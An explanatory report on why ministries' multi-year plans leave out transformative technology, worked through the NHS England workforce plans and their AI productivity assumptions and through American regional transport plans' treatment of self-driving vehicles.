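# Why government plans for health, transport, education and defence leave out transformative technology, and what can be done about it

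## How ministries write multi-year plans and where technology enters

A sectoral plan is a multi-year plan by one ministry or agency for its own field. It might set out how many nurses the health service will employ, which roads the country will widen, how many teachers its colleges will train, or which ships its navy will order. Most sectoral plans run for five to twenty years. A plan's planning horizon is the last year for which it makes projections or commitments. Governments plan this far ahead because hospitals and roads take years to build, surgeons take years to train, and all of them stay in service for decades.

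Over such a span, a new technology may change what people want from a service, how many staff it needs, or what it costs. A technology is transformative for a sector if it could change any of these enough to alter the plan's main decisions. Software that reads X-rays, for example, could transform radiology without affecting road-building. Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation are the obvious candidates at present. Some ministries leave them out of their plans, some give them a paragraph, and a few have based their staffing numbers on them.

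### From a demand forecast to a published plan

Details vary between countries, but planners generally start by forecasting demand. A health ministry takes a population projection, splits it by age, and multiplies each group by the rate at which people of that age now use hospitals. A transport ministry does something similar with trips, incomes, jobs and car ownership. Nearly all these rates come from past data. The British Department for Transport acknowledges in its *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026), a guide for people who assess road and rail schemes, that transport models typically treat the past as a good indicator of the future. Planners have little choice, since they have no data on the future, but this means that forecasts leave out a new technology unless somebody adds it.

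Next the planners convert demand into staff, buildings or equipment, using an estimate of how much work one nurse, one ward or one lane of motorway can handle. Then they estimate what these will cost. British transport planners add a standard allowance for optimism to this estimate, because people who promote a scheme tend to underestimate its cost.

The ministry negotiates the costed plan with the finance ministry. Negotiation favours a single set of figures, which is one reason most plans rest on a core scenario (also called the baseline), the one projection behind all the main numbers. But the OECD points out in *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) that a finance ministry may require every department to consider alternative futures in its submissions. The ministry then publishes the plan and revises it some years later, often after an election or a new budget round. A technology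 that planners left out of one edition can still enter the next, so an omission does more harm when officials revise the plan every ten years than when they revise it every two.

### Where a technology can enter

The least visible entry point is the productivity assumption, the yearly rise in output per worker or per pound that a plan takes for granted. Take an invented health ministry with 1,000 radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Demand for scans grows at a yearly rate *g*, and the number of scans each radiologist can handle grows at a yearly rate *p*. After *T* years the ministry needs

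radiologists in year *T* = 1,000 × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *p*))^*T*

If *g* is 2.5 per cent and *T* is fifteen years, the ministry needs about 1,340 radiologists when *p* is 0.5 per cent, about 1,160 when *p* is 1.5 per cent, and about 930, fewer than it already has, when *p* is 3 per cent. The value chosen for *p*, which may occupy one line of an annex, therefore determines whether the ministry plans to expand or reduce its workforce.

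Economists have the same trouble with whole economies. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), but they reach very different results because they start from different assumptions.

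A ministry can also keep its core scenario and model an alternative, such as one in which software reads half the scans or driverless cars double the traffic. Planners then run a stress test, checking how the plan would perform in each scenario. The Department for Transport tells its analysts to do this as standard and not to focus exclusively on the core scenario. It also distinguishes inputs that a decision-maker can influence from those it can't, and notes that central government can influence more of them than a local authority can. Because a national ministry, unlike a county council, helps to decide when self-driving cars arrive, its scenarios about them are partly about its own policy.

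The last way technology enters a plan is through a decision about what to buy or whom to train. The invented health ministry might order scan-reading software for every hospital, or move some of its training places from radiology to a specialty with more physical work. It could do either without changing its productivity assumption, and plans are sometimes inconsistent in this way, with money for the technology in one chapter and staffing figures that ignore it in another.

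### Four degrees of inclusion

There are four degrees of inclusion, which describe how far a technology enters a plan. We can tell them apart by deleting every reference to the technology and seeing what else in the plan has to change. The table applies this test to the invented ministry and its 1,000 radiologists.

| Degree of inclusion | What the invented ministry does | What changes after the deletion |
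|---|---|---|
| Absent | It projects scans and radiologists for fifteen years and never refers to scan-reading software | Nothing |
| Mentioned | It praises the software in a box on innovation and promises pilots, while planning for 1,340 radiologists | The box goes, and the figure stays at 1,340 |
| Put into numbers | It raises the productivity assumption and reports a need for 1,160 radiologists, but funds the same training places as before | The projection changes, and the training budget does not |
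| Changing a decision | It funds fewer radiology places, or buys the software, or sets a date for choosing between the two | The ministry would train or buy something different |

A scenario in an annex counts as "put into numbers" if planners calculated it, even if the core scenario leaves the technology out. An AI strategy that the ministry publishes separately does not count unless its contents reach the plan that allocates staff and money. A higher degree does not mean a better plan. For example, a ministry that cuts training places in anticipation of software that never works has included the technology to the highest degree, but its patients would have been better off if the plan had never mentioned it.

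### Risk, deep uncertainty and scenarios

Whether planners should put numbers on a technology depends partly on what kind of uncertainty they face. The Department for Transport uses "risk" to mean the milder kind, which analysts can quantify with probabilities. A ministry that has built 200 roads, for example, knows roughly how often costs overrun and by how much. It can use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random outcomes from that record, to estimate a reasonable range of costs for the next road.

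Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on probabilities or on how the system works. One example is the share of medical scans that software will read without a doctor in 2041. There is no large record of earlier cases from which to estimate that share, and experts disagree about both the number and what will determine it, including whether the software will be good enough, whether regulators will allow it, and whether cheaper scans will lead doctors to order more of them. A simulation would still produce a tidy curve, but the curve would only reflect its maker's assumptions.

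The discount rate that the British Treasury applies to future benefits includes 1 per cent a year for events that nobody can foresee, in the form of a small chance of national catastrophe. This allowance reduces every scheme's distant benefits at the same rate, so it doesn't help planners judge which scheme would work best in a changed world.

When uncertainty is deep, governments use scenarios instead of forecasts. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and it can turn out wrong. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that planners use to test a plan, not to predict what will happen. Foresight is the organised study of several such futures to inform present decisions. It usually begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to policy. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office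 for Science, describes five scenarios for the British government and expressly gives no estimate of how likely each one is. That is honest, but a finance ministry official deciding how much to spend on insurance against a scenario needs at least a rough idea of its odds.

The same office writes that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. That seems too strong for AI. Five years of results from hospitals that use the software would resolve much of the uncertainty about radiology, but the ministry may have to decide before those five years are up.

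### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a response and having it in place. In Britain a medical degree usually takes five years, general hospital training takes two more, and specialist training in radiology takes about another five. A student who starts in the autumn of 2027 will finish around 2039 and may work into the 2070s. A large road commonly takes ten years or more from first study to opening, and much of that time goes on modelling traffic, choosing a route, consulting residents, getting legal consent and buying land before construction starts. By contrast, a hospital that already has digital scans can often buy and install software that reads them within a year or two.

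These differences in lead time determine how long a ministry can wait before acting. With a short lead time, it can watch and respond. But if it discovers in 2035 that it has too few radiologists, a larger student intake will not help until the late 2040s. If it trains too many, it will have spent a great deal of public money, and several hundred people will have given a decade of their lives, on skills that are less useful than they were promised. The ministry must risk one of these mistakes before the evidence is in.

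Even with long lead times, a ministry sets the student intake one year at a time, so it can change course between cohorts. An adaptive plan states in advance which observations would lead the ministry to raise or cut the intake. The measured value at which the plan requires a new decision is called a trigger point. This method helps only if the trigger gives more notice than the response needs. Five years' notice is ample for buying software but too short for training doctors.

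### AI at the end of 2026, and how far the forecasts diverge

AI systems now work for long stretches without supervision and outperform experts in some fields. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that the best models can finish on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Models may not be able to work as independently outside software. Progress has since sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

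The wider economy has changed little by comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff with most of its analysis from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and effects on jobs and productivity were small. These findings broadly support the conclusion a Stanford panel that reviews the state of AI reached in November, that AI "is not yet paying its way", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel also thought that scaling, or improving models by making them bigger, was hitting limits, which is in some tension with METR's estimate.

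AI's capabilities are advancing faster than its use, and forecasters disagree about which of the two to extrapolate. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolate capability. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. A student who entered medical school this autumn will be in the second year by then. The group published quickly and says that its modelling may contain errors. It had also changed its view quickly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model gave a probability below 4 per cent to the acceleration that METR's estimate implies.

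Others revised their forecasts in the same direction. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions, including one from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030. By 19 November, the trade press that American officials read had reported the news in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

Forecasters who expect AI to spread slowly start from how technologies come into use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers AI transformative and compares it to the industrial revolution. But his July conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), draws on the history of technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to go from invention to products and then to general use. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Lambert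 (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, thinks the revolution could take a century, partly because society resists change more than it did in earlier eras. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, which the AI Futures Project expects next year.

Even if transformative AI comes, rapid economic growth need not follow. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They still call growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely over the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. What a finance ministry can afford in 2036 depends heavily on which rate proves right. Over a decade,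 growth of 10 per cent a year would make an economy 2.6 times as large, 4.5 per cent would make it about 1.55 times as large, and 2 per cent would make it 1.22 times as large.

Some economists would rather describe the range than pick a point in it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, model three scenarios for the United States. Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), gives the results for 2030:

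| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | GDP, compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% |

In the modest case, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares to the arrival of the internet, the change would hardly show in national statistics. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme case the economy would be growing by 15 per cent a year in 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers would have no job.

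Surveys of people's expectations differ. Korinek and colleagues also polled American adults, whose views varied widely, and the median answers fit the substantial scenario. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, experienced forecasters and the general public. In every group, roughly four in five people expected life in late 2030 to be broadly similar to life in 2026. The economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance, according to the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey closed in February 2026, well before the November revisions, and some respondents would presumably answer differently now. But even 14 per cent is much higher than the odds of some floods and epidemics that ministries routinely prepare for.

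The plausible futures range from a 2030 in which a health ministry notices AI mainly as a line in its software budget to one in which machines can do most of what its office staff and many of its doctors do. Each forecaster here can state a probability, but they disagree about both the probabilities and the theories behind them, so this is deep uncertainty in the strict sense. National growth figures are also a poor guide to any single sector. Radiology could change beyond recognition even if the economy grows by only 2 per cent a year, while road-building could stay much as it is with growth of 5 per cent.

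### Explanations to test

When a ministry leaves such a technology out of its plan, or mentions it and changes nothing, at least six explanations are possible:

- Mandate boundaries: officials regard the technology as another ministry's business.
- Aversion to uncertainty: planners leave out what they cannot defend with a number.
- Lobbying: groups that gain from present arrangements press the ministry to keep planning for them.
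- Short political horizons: ministers would pay for the hard choice now, and their successors would collect the benefit.
- Past false alarms: earlier technologies arrived late or never, and planners learned to discount the next one.
- Justified waiting: the ministry knows about the technology and has good reason to decide later.

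## Health: workforce plans for the NHS in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England provides tax-funded care, mostly free of charge, and employs about 1.7 million people. For decades nobody planned this workforce as a whole. When hospitals ran short of doctors or nurses, they recruited abroad or hired temporary staff. In January 2022 the government asked NHS England, the body that runs the service, for a long-term staffing plan. NHS England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023), published in June, covers the period to 2036/37.

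NHS England calculated that it was short of about 150,000 full-time workers and was using temporary staff to fill the gap. Without new measures, it expected the shortfall to reach 260,000 to 360,000 by 2036/37. Its main remedy was to train more people. Medical schools would double their intake to 15,000 a year by 2031/32, and places for adult nursing, the largest branch of the profession, would rise by 92 per cent to nearly 38,000. The permanent workforce would grow from 1.4 million to between 2.2 and 2.3 million. The government promised £2.4 billion for the first stage of the training expansion, up to 2028/29.

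### How the 2023 model worked

The National Audit Office describes the calculation behind these figures in *NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024). It audits public spending independently of ministers and had full access to the model.

The modellers fed data from 18 existing models into a central program that covered 52 professions for every year to 2036/37. To project supply, they counted the permanent staff employed in March 2022, added the people they expected to join and subtracted those they expected to leave. To project demand, they counted permanent and temporary staff and raised the total in proportion to the work they expected. They assumed that from 2025/26 hospital admissions would grow by 1.4 per cent a year, visits to accident and emergency departments by 3.1 per cent, and mental health services by 4.2 per cent. At those rates, emergency departments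 would receive 41 million visits in 2036/37, up from 23 million in 2021/22.

The modellers then reduced the demand for staff to allow for rising productivity, as in the earlier radiologist example. They assumed that productivity would grow by 1.5 per cent a year up to 2024/25, not at all for the next two years, and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2027/28. After a decade of growth at 0.8 per cent a year, 92 people can do the work that 100 did at the start.

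Even with better productivity and retention, the program projected too few staff. Analysts copied its results into spreadsheets and changed the numbers of students and overseas recruits by hand until supply roughly matched demand. This step made the number of students depend on the productivity assumption. If the modellers had expected software to take over more of the work, the gap would have been smaller and the analysts would have needed fewer students to close it.

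### What the modellers assumed about technology

NHS England had high but general expectations of AI. It wrote that genomics and AI "will transform our ability to prevent, diagnose, treat and manage disease", and promised to convene an expert group on how the NHS could use AI. It also listed speech recognition and remote monitoring among the tools that would give staff more time with patients.

The numbers are harder to follow, because the published plan and the model behind it use different productivity rates. The plan refers to gains of 1.5 to 2 per cent a year, roughly double the 0.8 per cent in the model. NHS England told the auditors that the higher figure also covered changes already implicit in its forecasts for each service, and broke it down like this:

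| Source of the gain | Staff saved per year |
|---|---|
| Better technology and buildings | 0.5–1% |
| Better-organised hospital care | 0.4% |
| Care in cheaper settings | 0.2% |
| New, less expensive roles | 0.2% |
| Adjusting to COVID-19 | 0.2% |

The first line combines AI with every other technology and with new hospital buildings, so a reader can't tell whether NHS England expected AI to save the work of many thousands of staff or almost none.

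The modellers tested other rates of productivity growth, but only from 0.6 to 0.93 per cent a year. This gave a requirement of 313,000 to 326,000 adult nurses in 2036/37, a spread of about 4 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent a year from 2027/28 onwards would have lowered the requirement by roughly 35,000 nurses, and a decade of stagnation would have raised it by about 26,000. Both outcomes are well outside NHS England's published range, although the 2 per cent rate is close to its stated ambition.

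### What the auditors found

The auditors praised NHS England for linking its staffing plans to its service plans for the first time, and they found the central program to be of good quality. With help from the modellers, they reproduced the program's results, but they could not reproduce the published plan because the analysts had not recorded their manual adjustments to student numbers and overseas recruitment. When NHS England tried to repeat part of that work, it got 13 to 17 per cent fewer medical school places than before, a difference of 2,000 to 2,500 students a year on an intake of 15,000. The state paid about £163,000 towards each medical student's degree in 2017. At that rate, the difference would cost more than £300 million for each year's intake.

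The auditors thought several assumptions were optimistic. Official statistics put the long-term growth of health care productivity at about 0.7 per cent a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19. That measure covers buildings and equipment as well as staff, so it isn't directly comparable with the model's 0.8 per cent, but it includes both good and bad years and stops before the pandemic, when productivity fell by about 26 per cent in a single year. The modellers also assumed that a newly qualified worker does as much work as an experienced one, even though the NHS was about to take on many newly qualified workers. And they assumed that the NHS would recruit no doctors from abroad by the final years of the plan, which the auditors called unreasonable.

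NHS England told its readers little about how uncertain all this was. It published a single scenario for health service demand, with no version in which demand grew more slowly or the government had less money to spend. The modellers understood the uncertainties well, according to the auditors, but their program made new scenarios laborious to run, because each one required several colleagues and a new set of input data. Modellers working this way will run few scenarios, which is a more mundane reason for leaving out a technology than any of the six explanations listed earlier.

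The model also stopped too early to test its most expensive recommendation. A student who enters medical school in 2031/32, when the intake reaches 15,000, will become a hospital consultant (a senior specialist) in 2043/44 at the earliest, seven years after the planning period ends. The auditors recommended a stress test over a longer period because the country could train too many doctors if hospitals kept hiring from abroad. AI that took over part of a consultant's work in the 2040s would add to any surplus.

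The auditors saw one safeguard, which was that the number of training places could still change. The government had committed money only up to 2028/29, and NHS England had promised new projections about every two years. But the government then changed, and by December 2026, three and a half years after the first plan, ministers had still not published its replacement.

### The government changes direction

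The Labour government that took office in July 2024 announced a new workforce plan the same year. In *Government to tackle NHS workforce crisis with refreshed plan*, the Department of Health and Social Care objected that the 2023 plan would raise the number of hospital consultants by 49 per cent but the number of fully qualified general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) by only 4 per cent. Ministers wanted more care outside hospitals, so their first objection was about where staff would work and had little to do with technology.

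The Department of Health and Social Care published *Fit for the Future* (2025), a ten-year plan for the health service, in July 2025. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds research on health policy, reports that the government went further in its criticism of the old projections, dismissing them as "fiction" because they carried past trends into the future. The government still expected the workforce to grow by 2035, but more slowly than the 2023 plan had envisaged, because teams would have a better mix of skills, and technology would free up their time. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told Parliament that new technology would bring "big productivity gains", as The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan* (2025). He promised the detailed workforce plan for that autumn.

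No plan appeared that autumn. In May 2026, days after Streeting resigned, the Financial Times reported on a draft it had seen. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, a summary of the newspaper's account, officials proposed limiting growth in NHS staff numbers to 1.1 to 2 per cent a year, compared with 2.6 to 2.9 per cent in the 2023 plan. They called the old targets "a path to financial ruin". They also wrote that AI could "completely substitute" for some roles and help clinicians by preparing a consultation, flagging a patient's level of risk and picking out key information.

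The figure that caused most alarm was for nurses. The Royal College of Nursing, in *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026), states that the proposals would cut the planned increase from 170,000–190,000 nurses to 50,000. The college describes the larger figure as growth over a decade, but in the 2023 plan it covers the fifteen years from 2021/22, which makes 11,000 to 13,000 nurses a year. If the 50,000 refers to the ten years of the new plan, the NHS would add 5,000 a year. That would still be a very large cut, but planned annual growth would fall by rather more than half, instead of the almost three quarters that the totals suggest.

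### The unions' case

On 11 June 2026 six organisations that together represent over a million NHS staff asked the new health secretary, James Murray, to pause the plan. They were the Royal College of Nursing, the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' union), the Society for Acute Medicine, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the Queen's Institute of Community Nursing and the trade union Unite. In their letter, which the nursing college published, they argued that the plan's assumptions about AI and digital tools risked exaggerating near-term productivity gains "without sufficient evidence or safeguards".

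They had other reasons too. The Office for National Statistics expects the number of people in England aged 75 and over, who use the NHS heavily, to rise by 1.1 million, or 19 per cent, between 2026 and 2036. Care outside hospitals might attract new patients instead of reducing hospitals' work. The six also asked the government not to assume that the NHS has the right number of staff now. If planners start from a workforce that is too small and multiply it by the growth in demand, they will carry the shortage into every later year.

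The nursing college points to signs that the shortage is already severe. The NHS added only 1,200 staff in the year to March 2026, the smallest increase in thirteen years. In May the college surveyed 13,000 nurses, and 22 per cent reported a high risk of harm to patients because of low staff numbers. The survey is reasonable evidence that many nurses feel unable to work safely, though it is a weak guide to how often patients come to harm because the college is a union surveying its own members.

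The BMA had attacked the draft in May, in *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026). Its workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, compared Britain's 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people with Germany's 4.6, and doubted that the NHS could adopt AI well when some of its institutions still struggle with decades-old technology. He accepted that AI can help doctors, as did Nicola Ranger, the head of the nursing college, who thought it would probably be valuable for administration and for diagnosing some conditions. Both rejected the idea that it could replace staff. Unions have members to protect and would probably oppose a smaller workforce on any grounds, but ministers still have to answer the argument about old technology.

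### The government's case

Ministers can point first to affordability. The 2023 plan assumed that the country would pay for whatever care people needed, and the auditors criticised it for not estimating the cost of different levels of demand. A workforce more than 50% larger than in 2021/22 would need continuing spending on wages, buildings and equipment, but the Treasury had promised to fund only the first few years of training.

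The second argument is that extra staff have delivered less care than planners expected. *Oppose the new Health Plan*, by the campaign group Keep Our NHS Public, quotes the Financial Times's account of the draft. In the draft, officials noted that the number of doctors had risen by half over a decade without better access or outcomes for patients, while productivity fell. The group blames burnout and the after-effects of the pandemic. It may well be right, in which case some of the lost productivity could return as staff recover. But the auditors also found that, after the pandemic, the NHS's workforce and costs kept rising while the amount of care it delivered stayed below its earlier level. Hiring more people into the same system would therefore be a doubtful remedy even if AI did not exist.

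Murray made the positive case on the day he received the letter, in *Health and Social Care Secretary speech at NHS ConfedExpo 2026* (Murray, 2026). He told health service leaders that waiting lists had fallen by more than 400,000 in two years and that the NHS was living within its budget for the first time in nearly a decade. He wanted "the fullest possible use of technology, digitisation and AI". His example was the tax authority, which he oversaw in his previous job. It plans to handle 90 per cent of its dealings with the public digitally by 2030 and is already moving staff from routine enquiries to complicated cases.

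The tax office is an encouraging precedent for similar work in health care, such as booking appointments, answering routine questions and writing letters. It is much weaker evidence about hospital wards, where nurses have to turn, wash, feed and reassure patients. The fall in waiting lists is more relevant because it shows that the NHS can improve while its workforce grows slowly. It does not show that this can continue for ten years, or that technology caused the improvement.

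The King's Fund, a health think tank, called slower growth in staff numbers "a valid political choice". But it asked the government to show, using realistic assumptions about productivity, why it was confident that the NHS could improve with fewer staff than earlier plans had foreseen.

### What different rates of productivity would mean

The government's target for the NHS is productivity growth of 2 per cent a year. In 2025 the Health Foundation and the Strategy Unit, a team of analysts within the NHS, asked specialists to estimate future growth in a structured exercise called an expert elicitation. The central estimate was 0.7 per cent a year over the next five years and 1.0 per cent a year over ten, which implies about 1.3 per cent a year in the second five years. The experts expected growth to stay close to its long-term average at first and then rise modestly, but to remain well below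 the target throughout.

To see what is at stake, suppose that the NHS starts with 1.4 million staff and that demand for its work grows by 3 per cent a year for ten years. The demand figure is only an illustration. The formula from the radiology example, with *p* again as yearly productivity growth, gives the number of staff it needs at the end:

1.4 million × (1.03 / (1 + *p*))^10

| Productivity growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Extra staff after ten years | Growth in staff per year |
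|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Experts' estimate for five years | 355,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.8% | Main rate in the 2023 model | 337,000 | 2.2% |
| 1.0% | Experts' estimate for ten years | 303,000 | 2.0% |
| 2.0% | Government target | 143,000 | 1.0% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 212,000 people. If ministers staffed the NHS for 2 per cent and got 0.7 per cent, it would have about 12 per cent fewer workers than it needed.

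The last column can be compared with the leaked draft, in which staff numbers grow by 1.1 to 2 per cent a year. With demand rising at 3 per cent, the upper end of that range requires productivity growth of about 1 per cent, which is what the experts expected over ten years. The lower end is much riskier because it requires about 1.9 per cent, which is nearly the full target and far faster than NHS productivity has grown for most of the past thirty years.

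Other assumptions matter as much as AI. If demand grew by 3.5 per cent a year, which is closer to the rate implied by the 2023 plan, the NHS would need 220,000 extra staff even with productivity growth of 2 per cent. If the NHS already needs 1.55 million people, counting the gap that temporary staff filled in 2021/22, the permanent workforce would have to grow by about 309,000 with demand growth of 3 per cent and productivity growth of 2 per cent. Accepting the unions' complaint about the starting point therefore adds about 166,000 to the extra staff needed in this example, slightly more than lowering productivity growth from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would.

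### Does technology free staff time?

In 2023, NHS England expected technology and better buildings together to save 0.5 to 1 per cent of staff a year, which is between a quarter and a half of the current target. The rest would have to come from reorganising care and changing who does which tasks. In internal documents, NHS England described the total saving of 1.5 to 2 per cent as "highly ambitious". It also set conditions, including that the NHS would double its spending on digital services and complete 40 new hospital schemes by 2030. By the time of the audit, the government planned to complete only 32 by that date.

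Savings on paperwork also tend to come once, whereas the target is annual growth. If a doctor works eight hours a day and spends two of them on notes and letters, software that halves the paperwork saves one hour. Spending that whole hour with patients would raise the time they get from six hours to seven, or by about 17 per cent, but spread over ten years that is only 1.6 per cent a year. If half the saved hour goes on checking the software's work or on leaving closer to the official end of a shift, the gain falls to 0.8 per cent a year. Productivity growth of 2 per cent a year for a decade requires 22 per cent more output from each worker, across a workforce that includes porters, cleaners and care assistants as well as doctors. Better note-taking alone won't deliver that, so AI would have to take over some clinical decisions or keep patients out of hospital altogether.

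AI may become able to do this sooner than the experts assumed in 2025, since its capabilities have advanced quickly in 2026. But the NHS has to install it, connect it to old record systems, check its work and train people to use it, and the staff who do these things have been among the first to lose their jobs. According to an April blog post from the University of York (2026), NHS England told its regional planning boards to cut their running costs by up to half, and hospitals to reverse half the growth in their corporate costs. Digital specialists often count as corporate overheads, so the cuts fell heavily on them. If ministers want technology to make a smaller clinical workforce possible, losing these specialists is likely to make that harder.

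In July 2026, however, the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools as part of a £10 billion programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). If the NHS records how many patients each team sees before and after getting the tools, planners could have much better evidence within two or three years than any panel of experts can give them today.

Training too few staff is harder to correct than training too many. If the NHS trains too many nurses, it can reduce the surplus fairly quickly by hiring less, because nearly 7 per cent of adult nurses leave the service each year. That would make it harder for new graduates to find jobs, and the BMA complains that some fully qualified doctors already can't find work. If the NHS trains too few, it needs three years to produce a nurse and twelve to fifteen to produce a consultant. In the past it filled such gaps from abroad. According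 to the Nuffield Trust's *Plan B*, 30 per cent of nurses working in the NHS in England now have a foreign nationality, up from 15 per cent in 2009. But the government intends to reduce overseas recruits to less than 10 per cent of new joiners. It would therefore be relying on technology while giving up the quickest way to fill gaps if the technology fell short. It would be safer to keep overseas recruitment open as a reserve, or to make cuts in training places depend on productivity gains that the NHS has already measured.

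### A plan still unpublished

The plan stalled even though the government did not formally grant the pause. In July 2026 Murray told a parliamentary committee that "the work is largely done". Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’* reports that Samantha Jones, his department's most senior official, attributed the delay to possible political change after the prime minister stepped down. By October Andy Burnham had become prime minister and Yvette Cooper had become the third health secretary within the year. *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes* (Lister, 2026) cites a Times report that Burnham and his chancellor, John Healey, had written to Cooper to rule out much extra money.

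In his budget on 28 October, Healey then announced a review of NHS productivity and AI, "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin" (Pye, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Several months earlier, officials had largely finished a workforce plan that already relied on gains from AI. *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported on 3 December that the plan was now expected in the new year. Cooper's version may differ from the draft that newspapers saw in May. Tight budgets give her a reason to keep the slower growth in staff, and the review could provide evidence to support it.

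### How far AI entered each plan

The 2023 plan's figures included technology in general, through the 0.5 to 1 per cent a year that NHS England credited to technology and buildings, but the plan only mentioned AI. The deletion test from the previous section shows this fairly clearly. If an editor had removed the passages on AI and the promised expert group, no identifiable projection or training place would have had to change.

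If the reports about the leaked draft are accurate and ministers adopt it, the draft reaches the highest degree, in which AI changes a decision. Officials proposed to recruit tens of thousands fewer nurses and gave technology as one of their reasons. But it is hard to tell whether AI changed that decision. Without AI in the draft, the government would still want to move care out of hospitals and would still be short of money, so it might well settle on the same 50,000 nurses. In that case, the decision would rest on the budget, and AI would only make it easier to defend. Ministers could settle the matter by publishing how many posts they expect AI to replace, in which professions and by what year.

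## Transport: American regional plans and self-driving vehicles

American transport planners have had longer than the NHS to decide what to do about automation. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010, and researchers have checked several times since 2014 whether regional transport plans take account of them. These cars could change how much people travel and how many cars fit on a road, which together determine whether a region needs another lane.

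### The rules for a regional plan

In the United States, each urban area with more than 50,000 residents has a metropolitan planning organization (MPO) that writes its long-term transport plan. There are now more than 400 MPOs. They date from a highway act of 1962, when their main task was to coordinate the building of the interstate motorways. *Planning for uncertain transportation futures* (McAslan, Kenney and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. Local politicians and heads of transport agencies sit on the board, and a professional staff does the modelling. Most MPOs own no roads and cannot make policy for the cities in their region. Their influence comes from a four-year list of projects. A project must be on the list to receive federal money, and the list must agree with the long-term plan.

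Federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, require the plan to look at least 20 years ahead. Even an MPO's boundary depends on a forecast, because it must include the land that planners expect to become urban within 20 years, under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The plan must also be "fiscally constrained", according to the Federal Transit Administration's guide *Metropolitan Transportation Plan (MTP)*. In practice, planners may include only projects that they can reasonably expect to pay for. Someone who wants $50 million for driverless shuttles therefore has to take it from a project that a mayor on the board already supports.

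MPOs must update the plan every four years if the region's air breaches federal pollution limits, and every five years otherwise. They can also revise it at any time in between without extending its horizon, according to *2050 RTP Appendix C RTP Update Process and Compliance* from TRPC, the planning council for the Thurston region of Washington State. A 20-year plan is therefore much easier to change than its horizon suggests, and a region will replace it at least three times before it runs out.

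The forecasts come from travel models, which federal rules also require. A traditional model estimates, in four steps, how many trips each neighbourhood produces, where those trips go, whether people make them by car or some other way, and which roads they take. American planners, like British ones, fit these steps to past travel, and no survey from 2014 could show how people would use a car that drives itself. Children and frail people might make trips they could not make before, and commuters might accept longer journeys if they could sleep on the way. The cars would also make some journeys empty, and a model of people's trips has no obvious way to include those.

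### From one plan in 25 to 41 in 52

Erick Guerra of the University of Pennsylvania read the plans that the 25 largest metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) had in force in spring 2014. Guerra (2015), in *New Research*, reports that only one mentioned self-driving vehicles. Philadelphia's plan mentioned them in a sidebar about how uncertain the technology was, according to Government Technology's *Ironically, Government Planners Don’t Have Plans for Autonomous Vehicles*.

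Guerra also interviewed 15 planners, who spoke anonymously. Nearly all knew the subject well and expected large effects. He concluded that ignorance and scepticism did little to keep the technology out of the plans. The planners could not tell when the vehicles would arrive or how they would change travel, and they could not connect such a broad change to a decision about a particular road. "We don't know what the hell to do about it," one said. Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle had already built some of the first models of how self-driving cars might affect a region, but none of this work had reached their official plans.

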